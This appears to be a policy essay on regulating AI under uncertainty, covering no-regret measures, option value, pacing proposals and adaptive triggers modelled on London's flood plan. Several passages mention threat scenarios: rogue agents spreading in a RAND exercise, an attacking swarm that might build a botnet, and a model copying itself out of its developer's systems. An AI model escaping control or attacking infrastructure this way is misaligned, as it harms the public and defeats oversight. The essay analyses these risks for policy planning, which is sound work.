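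Participants in the RAND exercise were uncertain about the attacker, not about how developers would build AI. Isolating a data centre might help against China, terrorists or a rogue agent, but it could also cut off a hospital that relied on it. The participants wanted to know more about the side effects of emergency measures.

Fist and colleagues more cautiously call their measures low-regret. Their other criteria include avoiding new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. Even so, nine of their 23 recommendations concern controlling or tracking chips, or verifying what large data centres are doing. These would achieve little in the low-compute scenario. They also suggest that developers may be reducing the compute needed for training tenfold a year or more. At that rate, these nine measures could soon lose much of their value in the other scenarios too.

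Some of the nine measures would do little harm even if they turned out to be mistakes. A prize for verification technology, for instance, costs little if nobody wins it. Export controls could do more harm, through lost sales and disputes with allies.

Another RAND report, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), compares six types of national strategy and ends with several no-regret steps that could serve as the "initial foundations" of a larger strategy.

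### Government expertise in evaluating AI

The proposed CAISI budget would fund 184 staff at about $457,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. A core team of 40 would cost about $18 million a year at the same rate.

Such a team could be useful even if AI never became dangerous, because governments buy a lot of software and can't always tell which products work. If a government spent $3 billion a year on AI, the core team would pay for itself by preventing 0.6 per cent of that spending from being wasted, and the full staff by preventing 2.8 per cent.

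It could also help officials judge companies' claims. In another RAND exercise, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims. If the claim were false, a few competent evaluators could save the government far more than their salaries.

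Even in the low-compute scenario, evaluators could examine a captured copy of a system after an attack. Participants in the exercise about rogue agents wanted the government to be able to do this quickly.

Evaluators could do harm mainly by giving false reassurance. A hospital might trust a system because the government had tested it, even though the system had kept learning since the test. Evaluators can reduce this danger by dating their findings and refusing to certify a changing system as safe.

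Evaluators also depend on access to AI companies. CNAS expects that companies will not voluntarily share enough information as transparency becomes more costly for them. Fist and colleagues propose placing CAISI staff inside the companies. This could help, but staff who hope to work for a company later may be reluctant to criticise it.

A small team that studies several ways of building AI probably passes the test, because it has useful work in all five scenarios and little power to abuse. The full agency is only low-regret, because if the danger came from unknown small groups, most of its testers would have little to test, and the money might have been better spent on the pathogen-detection system.

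### Stronger cyber defence

Criminals already attack hospitals, so better defences are useful even if AI stays harmless. Jackson argues similarly that resilience in general protects an organisation's profits if AI incidents are mild, and could decide whether the organisation survives if they are severe.

But some defences cost more than the risk of ordinary crime would justify. Suppose that each hospital has a 3 per cent chance of a serious attack a year, and that spending $2 million would halve this chance for ten years.

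| | Cost of one attack | Expected saving over ten years | Net benefit if AI stays harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | $20 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Small hospital | $5 million | $0.75 million | −$1.25 million |

With these invented figures, protecting large hospitals is worth doing in every scenario, while protecting small ones is worth doing only if AI makes attacks more frequent or more damaging. A proposal to defend "critical infrastructure" may include both kinds of measure, so a government should test its parts separately.

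The same applies to the cyber measures that Fist and colleagues recommend. One would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source code. Another would translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents several common kinds of flaw. Both would help against ordinary criminals. But a repair could break a working system, or someone could steal a list of flaws before engineers had fixed them, so the projects would need careful testing and good security. They also depend on hospitals and other users installing the repaired software. If the money for installation is included, fixing the most widely used code is a strong candidate for a no-regret measure.

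A third proposal would have internet, cloud and financial companies share data so that defenders could track attacks across thousands of targets. This might catch attackers that no single company would notice. But it would give a dishonest official a detailed record of what innocent people do online, and the system would be hard to dismantle once companies and police relied on it. The proposal fails the fourth step unless the law strictly limits what companies share and who may search it.

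### Security requirements for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without paying to train it. Fist and colleagues want the US government to write guidelines for protecting weights from foreign states and to build a secure data centre of its own. They cite RAND estimates that a small version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million.

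If a government required developers to protect model weights from theft, the value of that protection would depend heavily on AI still being built as it is today. Weights are worth stealing as long as training is expensive and a finished model stays useful for months. In the low-compute scenario, a thief would gain more from the learning algorithm, which might fit in a small file or a published paper. With high-compute brain-like AI, the weights would still be valuable, but they would change as the system learned, and every working copy would need protection.

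Even if AI stayed harmless, companies would protect their model weights from competitors. Requiring them to defend against the best foreign intelligence agencies as well would raise their costs and might drive smaller developers out of the market.

Companies might not be able to meet the requirement alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its answers. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that preventing this could add about seven months to America's lead over China. So the benefit of securing weights depends partly on also preventing this kind of copying.

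Companies could move their most sensitive models to a secure government data centre in an emergency, but whoever controlled the site would then have unusual power. The arrangement might also be hard to reverse.

Strict security requirements are therefore not a no-regret measure, but they may still be justified for a government confident that leading AI will keep needing large data centres. The small secure data centre is closer to a low-regret measure, because a loss of up to $50 million is modest for a large state and engineers could use the site to learn how to protect other valuable systems.

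### Why mild measures pass most easily

The no-regret test can reject a measure that most people would want. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI developers has a net benefit of 50 if AI becomes dangerous and a net loss of 5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is positive whenever the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent. But it fails the test even if that chance is 90 per cent, because it still produces a net loss if AI doesn't become dangerous.

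A measure qualifies only if it is worth taking in every scenario, so adding a scenario can remove measures from the list but never add any. If analysts keep adding scenarios, they may be left with only inexpensive measures that have little effect, such as training courses and planning exercises.

A list of measures worth taking in every scenario may do almost nothing about the worst danger. Participants in the RAND exercise recommended stronger cyber defences, but many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once rogue agents had spread as widely as they had in the exercise's scenario. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will later seem urgent. Many of them would probably fail a strict no-regret test.

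Defenders of no-regret lists can reply that the lists are a minimum, not a complete plan, which fits how Mazarr and Agachi use the term. Some modest measures also make stronger action possible later. Fist and colleagues say their preferred way of slowing dangerous AI research would be impossible without preparation now. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to keep its long-term options open.

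This is a good reply as long as the government then writes the rest of the plan. A legislature that passes several popular measures may decide that it has dealt with AI and move on. To make that less likely, it could publish the list of measures together with the scenarios in which they would prevent little of the harm, and assign someone to work on each scenario.

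## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A measure that fails the no-regret test may still be worth taking, but a government then has to decide when. A legislature could license AI developers this year, or wait three years and know more about how they build AI. Economists compare such choices using option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Why waiting can have value

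In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who could develop a wilderness area now or later. If the planner waits, development is still possible next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it. They showed that when better information is on its way, the expected gain from building now must be large enough to make up for losing the chance to use that information. In a similar result published the same year, Claude Henry found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often.

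Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600, makes one widget a year forever and can't be resold. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, a firm that builds now can expect to earn $600 after costs. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises. Its expected profit is $773 in today's money, $173 more than if it builds now.

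Waiting works here because the firm will learn the new price whether or not it builds, and because no competitor takes its market in the meantime. Either condition may fail with AI.

### Laws and releases can both be hard to undo

Opponents of early regulation can use option value to argue for waiting, because laws are hard to change. Companies hire compliance staff and design products around a rule, and those that have paid to comply may lobby to keep it because it deters new competitors. The EU set its compute threshold in 2023 and kept it when it amended the AI Act in 2026, although many people wanted a different one.

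A government that delays the publication of a model's weights can still allow it a year later, but nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice leaves more options open, which is often restriction when a model might be dangerous.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing policies whose mistakes are easy to notice and cheap to correct.

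Brain-like AI is at the early stage of this dilemma. Governments could easily influence the research now, while few people work on it, but few officials would believe they needed to.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government can adopt a rule for AI developers now and will decide again in five years, with a 50 per cent chance that the paradigm shifts in between. The figures are invented net benefits.

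| Choice now | First period | Second period, no shift | Second period, shift | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 10 | 60 | −40 | 20 |
| Wait | −8 | 60 | 30 | 37 |
| Rule with built-in revision | 5 | 60 | 20 | 45 |

The rigid rule does the most good at first but does harm after a shift, because companies still have to meet duties that no longer fit and officials inspect the wrong things. The loss from waiting is 8 because existing systems do some damage in the meantime. The revisable rule does less good after a shift than a rule written from scratch, because companies and officials have to undo some of their earlier work.

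Waiting is worth 17 more than the rigid rule on average. It does 18 worse in the first period but 70 better after a shift, and a 50% chance of a shift makes that later gain worth 35.

The result depends on the chance of a shift, *r*. The rigid rule is worth 70 − 100*r*, waiting 52 − 30*r*, and the revisable rule 65 − 40*r*. Waiting beats the rigid rule if *r* is above about 26 per cent. The revisable rule beats the rigid one if *r* is above about 8 per cent, and beats waiting at any value of *r*. Scott Alexander's formula for the arrival of new paradigms gives between 8 and 71 per cent over five years, depending on which past advance one treats as comparable. Ministers who disagreed about which advance to use could still agree on the revisable rule.

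But the revisable rule's high score depends on someone actually revising it. Let *v* be the chance that someone does so after a shift, and suppose that an unrevised rule does as much harm as the rigid one. The revisable rule is then worth 15 + 30*v*, which is less than the value of waiting if *v* is below about 73 per cent.

Waiting has a similar weakness, since its value depends on officials recognising a shift. If they do so with probability *k*, and otherwise adopt a rule designed for the old paradigm, waiting is worth 2 + 35*k*. It therefore beats the rigid rule only if *k* is above about one half. A government that would not try to learn anything while it waits would do better to act now.

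### Harm that comes before the second decision

Let *q* be the chance that AI does a harm of 100 before the second decision, and suppose that only a rule already in force would prevent it. If the harm occurs, a government that waited loses 8, then 100, and gets none of the later benefits, which makes −108. The value of waiting is therefore:

37(1 − *q*) − 108*q* = 37 − 145*q*

This falls below the rigid rule's 20 once *q* passes about 12 per cent. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 1.6 per cent. So the more severe the harm someone expects from AI, the stronger the case for adopting even a rigid rule now instead of waiting for a better one.

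Claims of very short warning raise *q*. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Illinois signed its AI law in July 2026 and won't require audits until January 2028. A legislature that waited for clear signs of danger and then moved at that speed would be too late in either case.

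However, *q* counts only harm that the rule would prevent. If the rigid rule had a one-in-five chance of stopping the harm, *q* would have to exceed about 30 per cent for acting now to be better than waiting. Amodei's swarm would probably run in the data centre of a company that officials already know, where conditions on training and testing could help. Byrnes's system could come from a group that no rule reaches. His forecast therefore supports early safety research and public preparedness more strongly than it supports an early law on developers.

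### When companies know more than the regulator

In the two-period example, the government finds out for itself whether the paradigm has shifted. In practice, developers usually learn first and may have reasons to keep quiet. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this problem. A company develops a technology step by step, privately learns whether it is harmful, and keeps deciding whether to continue. The regulator sets how much the company must pay based on how far it develops the technology. But the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so the paper looks for the payment scheme with the best worst-case result.

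They find that a simple scheme achieves this, with a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far development may go. Below the quota, going further costs nothing extra. They compare the scheme to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under supervision and within set limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some kind of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

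An invented example shows why both parts are needed. Suppose the company and society would each gain 10 from the next step if the technology is safe, but the company would lose 10 and society 40 if it is harmful. The company will continue if it thinks the technology is more than 50 per cent likely to be safe, whereas society would want that likelihood to be at least 80 per cent. If the company becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, so there is no reason to interfere. The danger is that the company's estimate falls between 50 and 80 per cent, where it would continue but a regulator with the same information would want it to stop.

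The absence of accidents can push a company into this range. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent confident that a technology is safe, and a harmful technology has a 40 per cent chance of causing a visible accident at each step. After two steps without an accident, its confidence should rise to about 74 per cent. A tax on each step could correct the company's incentives at one stage, but if the harm to society grows faster than the company's own losses, the same tax will be too low later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a hard quota, or a tax that rises steeply enough to act like one, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

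The quota's drawback is that it also stops a company that has correctly learned that its technology is safe. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota, but only in response to its own beliefs. A government with its own competent evaluators could therefore raise the quota sooner if the technology was safe and lower it sooner if it wasn't.

Several of the assumptions behind this result are doubtful for AI. It assumes a single developer, with no rival that could overtake it. It also assumes that the regulator can observe how far development has gone and enforce the quota. The two economists suggest measuring AI progress by the size of frontier models, for instance the operations used in training, but a low-compute system could become dangerous without coming near such a quota. Finally, the result assumes that the regulator and the company start with the same probability that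 the technology is harmful, and the right quota depends on that probability. The scheme is robust to ignorance about what companies will learn, but it doesn't settle disputes about the starting probability, which are common under deep uncertainty.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, the company learns only by developing the technology further. They contrast Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), where everyone learns about the risks whatever they do, with Gans (2024), where people learn only if they adopt the technology. If Gans's assumption is closer to the truth, a government would learn nothing from a complete halt and would learn more from a small, supervised release. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that their results hardly change if the company also learns as time passes.

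### Paying now for better choices later

Some measures create an option, such as the staff in the mixed package who track how developers build AI. If they raised the chance of recognising a paradigm shift from 50 to 80 per cent, the value of waiting would rise by 10.5 in the two-period example.

The AGI Rideout strategy aims to give the United States more choices without slowing AI. Frelinger and Mueller think countries are more likely to race dangerously if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Inspired by what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could safely come second would have less reason to cut corners and could more easily slow down if it wanted to, although the strategy doesn't include restricting progress.

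On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Amodei. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026), but they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

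Such tools are worth having only if someone would use them. Suppose they cost 2, and there is a 10 per cent chance that slowing down becomes necessary, in which case it would be worth 50. If governments were certain to act when the time came, the tools would have an expected value of 5. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that governments would act, the expected value falls to 1.5, which is less than the tools cost.

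Competition makes it harder for companies to act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing. Such an agreement needs a way to check that everyone complies. Amodei's first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was therefore to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. His second step was coordination among democratic countries, and his third was coordination with authoritarian ones.

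### How much time a slowdown would buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is an option-value argument, because the case for delay depends on how much people can learn during it.

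In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more specific measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

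| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60 days' wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14 days' wait | 2 weeks and 4 weeks to Lifland's two milestones | Lifland |
| 14 days' wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
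| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

These estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and the estimates aren't independent evidence because they all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about a third of a year. The delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. If that ratio kept falling, delaying ASI by a full year would take a wait of more than six months.

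Other parts of Amodei's outline could add time by letting the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk and letting the agency in charge lengthen the waiting period. Companies can also use a short delay well. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the pretraining delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is the company's own count and doesn't show how serious the problems were, but it suggests that much of the delay's benefit came from the staff's work rather than from later capabilities.

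OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants to measure the steps partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity could also miss brain-like AI completely, because a system that learned from its own experience might predict text badly and still be dangerous.

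Amodei's waiting period also depends on how developers build AI. It begins when a company finishes a model, so it suits language models released in versions. A system that learns continually might never be finished and could improve its own methods every day. And if hundreds of small groups could build dangerous AI, agreements among a few large companies would slow only the developers who were easiest to find.

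### The case against delay

Delaying AI deprives people of benefits they could have had. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Patients who die before a delayed cure arrives suffer a harm as irreversible as any that AI could cause.

The other main objection to slowing down is that rivals will continue. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei shares part of the concern. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,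 he also wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the US.

A rough calculation shows how the harms of delay compare with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of the benefits of advanced AI. A one-year delay gives up one year of those benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If the delay also creates a 10 per cent chance that a hostile country takes the lead, and that would be as bad as losing 20 years of benefits, the required reduction rises to 6 points. Someone who thinks the present danger is 1 per cent should oppose the delay in both cases, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent could reasonably support it in both if researchers would make good use of the year.

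Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Congress could repeal such a ban, but creating superintelligence may be irreversible, so the ban keeps more options open as long as other countries don't build superintelligence first.

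Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead. A delay of 126 days would provide about a third of the time alignment needs if it needs one more year of work, but only about 3 per cent if it needs ten.

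## Writing rules that change when AI changes

In the two-period example, the revisable rule did better than waiting only if someone was at least 73 per cent likely to revise it after a paradigm change, and legislatures are seldom that reliable. Planners in other fields make revision more likely by agreeing in advance on what to monitor, which observation will trigger action, and what that action will be.

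### Planning the changes in advance

In 2001 Warren Walker and two colleagues described the method now called dynamic adaptive planning. Planners immediately adopt a first set of measures and list the assumptions behind them. For each assumption they choose a signpost, an observable fact to monitor, and a trigger, the value at which a prepared change takes effect. The change might protect the plan (for example, by giving testers more time) or correct it (for example, by replacing a threshold). Planners can also prepare for good news, such as evidence that a reporting duty is unnecessary. If a central assumption turns out to be false, they go back to the beginning and design a new plan.

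*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines this method with one that treats a plan as a route through a series of measures. Each measure has an "adaptation tipping point", beyond which it no longer meets its objective. Planners first ask what condition would make a measure fail, then use scenarios to estimate when that might happen. People can agree that a sea wall fails after a metre of sea-level rise even if they disagree about which decade the sea will rise that far.

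The next measure has to be working before the current one fails, so planners count backwards:

latest decision date = expected date of failure − lead time

If a flood wall will be too low in 2050 and a higher one takes 12 years to plan and build, a government has to decide by 2038. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* distinguishes this deadline from an earlier one that allows for uncertainty. If the wall might be too low as early as 2045, a cautious government would decide by 2033.

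### How London plans its flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a line of movable gates across the river in east London. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people. The plan for these defences dates from 2012, and *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives its trigger values. Heights are in metres above Britain's national reference level.

| Trigger | Response | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
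|---|---|---|---|
| The Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the defences upstream by 0.5 m | 2065 | 2050 |
| The water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 5.24 m at Southend | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| The water level with the same chance exceeds 6.5 m at the Barrier | Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1–1.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

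The plan limits how often the gates close because engineers need time between closures to maintain them. The Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier* lists 221 flood closures between 1982 and November 2025, or about five a year. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but a single year with that many closures doesn't meet the trigger, because the limit is an average.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found no statistically significant rise in Thames Barrier closures, but the agency still brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* explains that a new simulation had combined sea-level rise with tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors. If the agency had waited for closures to increase, it might have had too little time to build.

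When projections change, the deadlines move but the required heights of flood defences stay the same, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Landowners therefore know what they will have to build, even if they don't know exactly when. Keeping several options open also means the agency has to secure land for each of them, in an area where land is in great demand, until it chooses one by 2040.

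London's plan is good evidence that a public body can revise its deadlines before a disaster. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a trigger is reached, because the average number of closures is still far below the trigger of 50 and nobody knows whether a future government will pay for the walls on time. The sea is also easier to plan for than AI, because it rises slowly (about 3.6 millimetres a year at Southend between 1990 and 2018) and its level isn't affected by where a trigger is set.

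### A specimen plan for AI

If the government in the running example adopts the mixed package now, it could add the following plan. The trigger values and lead times are illustrative.

| Signpost | Who measures it | Trigger | Prepared response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable system trained far below the legal threshold | The government's AI testing team, every three months | A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP matches the first model that testers judged dangerous | Apply duties by research spending instead of compute; require DNA suppliers to screen orders; move money to preparedness | 12 months |
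| The share of training compute spent outside pretraining | Developers report it; auditors check their records | Two of the five largest developers exceed 50 per cent in two half-yearly reports running | Require safety cases for large RL runs; give inspectors access to environments and scorers | 6 months |
| A released system that keeps learning | Developers report it; the testing team repeats a fixed set of tests every week | A system with over 100,000 users changes its weights through use more than once a month | Make test certificates expire after 30 days; require a saved version that the developer can restore | 3 months |
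| A new entrant matching leading firms | The testing team, using unpublished tests | An unregistered developer comes within three months of the leaders | Register the developer; if three appear in a year, plan for many more | 1 month to register; 12 months to shift funds |

The first trigger follows from the lead time. Suppose the compute rule stops working when someone can build a dangerous system with 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed reach in 29 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, and officials need *L* years to confirm the finding and respond, they should act at:

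10²³ × *r*^*L*

With three months to confirm and 12 to respond, *L* is 1.25 years. The trigger should then be about 4 × 10²³ if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 9 × 10²³ if it falls sixfold, so a trigger of 10²⁴ covers both. A legislature that needed three years would have to act at about 2 × 10²⁵ with the sixfold fall, which is above the EU's present threshold.

Developers may already be close to the second trigger, judging by the figures for Grok 4 and Composer 1.5. But most companies don't publish these figures, so the government has to require companies to report them before it can use the signpost.

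*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) suggests that a signpost should be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to the people who must act, and connected to an institution that can act. These qualities can conflict. Measures of an underlying cause, such as sea level, tend to change before measures of harm, such as flood damage, but damage is more likely to persuade a minister. In AI, new research results might give the earliest warning, while serious incidents might give the most persuasive one.

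The conflict is sharpest for low-compute brain-like AI. If the warning is as short as Byrnes expects, waiting to test finished systems might leave no time for a 12-month response. Staff could instead watch for early results, such as a program that learns many unrelated skills from little experience. Such a result would be too weak to justify new legal duties, but it could prompt further research and planning. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and water supply, used a warning this way. Haasnoot and colleagues report that its group of ten outside experts flagged a possible acceleration in sea-level rise, which led to more research but did not change the timetable.

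False alarms are a problem for any signpost that officials check often. If a monthly test has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years is about 70 per cent. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 2 per cent if the errors are independent, but delays the response by a month. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the same faulty test question caused both alarms.

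### Legal tools for revision

A plan can specify the right response and still fail if nobody has the power to order it. Legislators can grant that power in several ways.

| Tool | Who makes the change | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold agreed in 2023 survived the July 2026 amendments |
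| Yearly review under California's SB 53 | A state department recommends; the legislature decides | The first recommendations are due by January 2027 |
| Rule made by a government agency | Officials | The United States updated its export-control definition of a "high-performance computer" six times within a decade |
| Sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date | The legislature renews the law or lets it lapse | Congress made 14 of 16 expiring Patriot Act powers permanent in 2006; its 1994 assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004 |
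| Broad standard, such as "reasonable care" | Courts, case by case | In 1916 New York's highest court extended a carmaker's duty of care to a driver who had bought from a dealer |

The EU's tool looks the most suitable. As Caputo notes, Article 51 requires the Commission to keep its criteria in line with technology. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can take three more. The threshold hasn't changed so far, so the power doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators. The Commission can therefore change the number of operations in the threshold, but it probably couldn't replace a rule based on compute with one based on the company.

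SB 53, the 2025 successor to the vetoed SB 1047, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions that determine who the law covers. The legislature can ignore these recommendations. If it accepted one made in January 2027 and passed an ordinary bill that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. That is too slow for three of the four responses in the specimen plan and barely fast enough for the other.

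Agency rules can change faster than statutes, but a new government can also remove them faster. The Commerce Secretary was meant to replace the compute thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order, according to Caputo, but the order lasted less than 15 months.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, but the technology may change at a different time. A ten-year clause would not help if the technology changed in year two. If legislators are busy or deadlocked in year ten, a useful protection could disappear. A broad standard, like liability rules generally, can cover a new method without an update. But judges usually rule after someone has been harmed, and until then companies have to guess what the court will require.

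The specimen plan could use a stronger version of these tools. Legislators would pass the prepared responses now, and each would take effect a set time after the testing team certified that its trigger had been met, unless the legislature voted to stop it. Legislative inaction would then no longer block the change. This would give the testing team a lot of power, so the law should let companies quickly challenge its measurements before an independent panel.

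### How adaptive rules fail

A measure can stop working just when officials need it. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon doubled every four months from that point, it would reach 128 hours in a year, but officials might only learn that it was above 16. They couldn't reliably tell whether a model had crossed a 40-hour trigger without longer tasks, so they have to fund those tasks before models outgrow the current ones.

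Other measures change too quickly for a legislature to follow. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent. On 3 September, it reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A legislature that reviewed the scores each April would have seen almost no progress in 2026 and would not have learned of the change until 2027. The foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent that day for the same model when it ran on software with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. A trigger set at 80 per cent would have been met only with that software, so the law has to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

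Some triggers are not binding. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company will add safeguards to its models, and earlier versions promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable position, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a promise to pause matters most when there is competition, and nobody outside the company could enforce this one. Anthropic later chose to delay a pretraining run, so voluntary restraint is possible, but outsiders can't count on it.

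Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* identifies a further weakness in companies' triggers, which mostly concern one type of danger at a time and tell one company what to do. If a model copied itself out of a company's computers but failed to improve itself, cloud providers, power companies and officials would all have to respond without knowing what the others intended. The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay invested too little to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate.

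Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside. Officials would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, then test them in exercises. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they didn't act. The bond would have to be large, because a company that would lose $500 million by pausing has little reason to pause to save a $100 million bond. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments, but accepts that some organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out. A registry would have made Anthropic's change easier for others to plan around, but wouldn't have prevented it.

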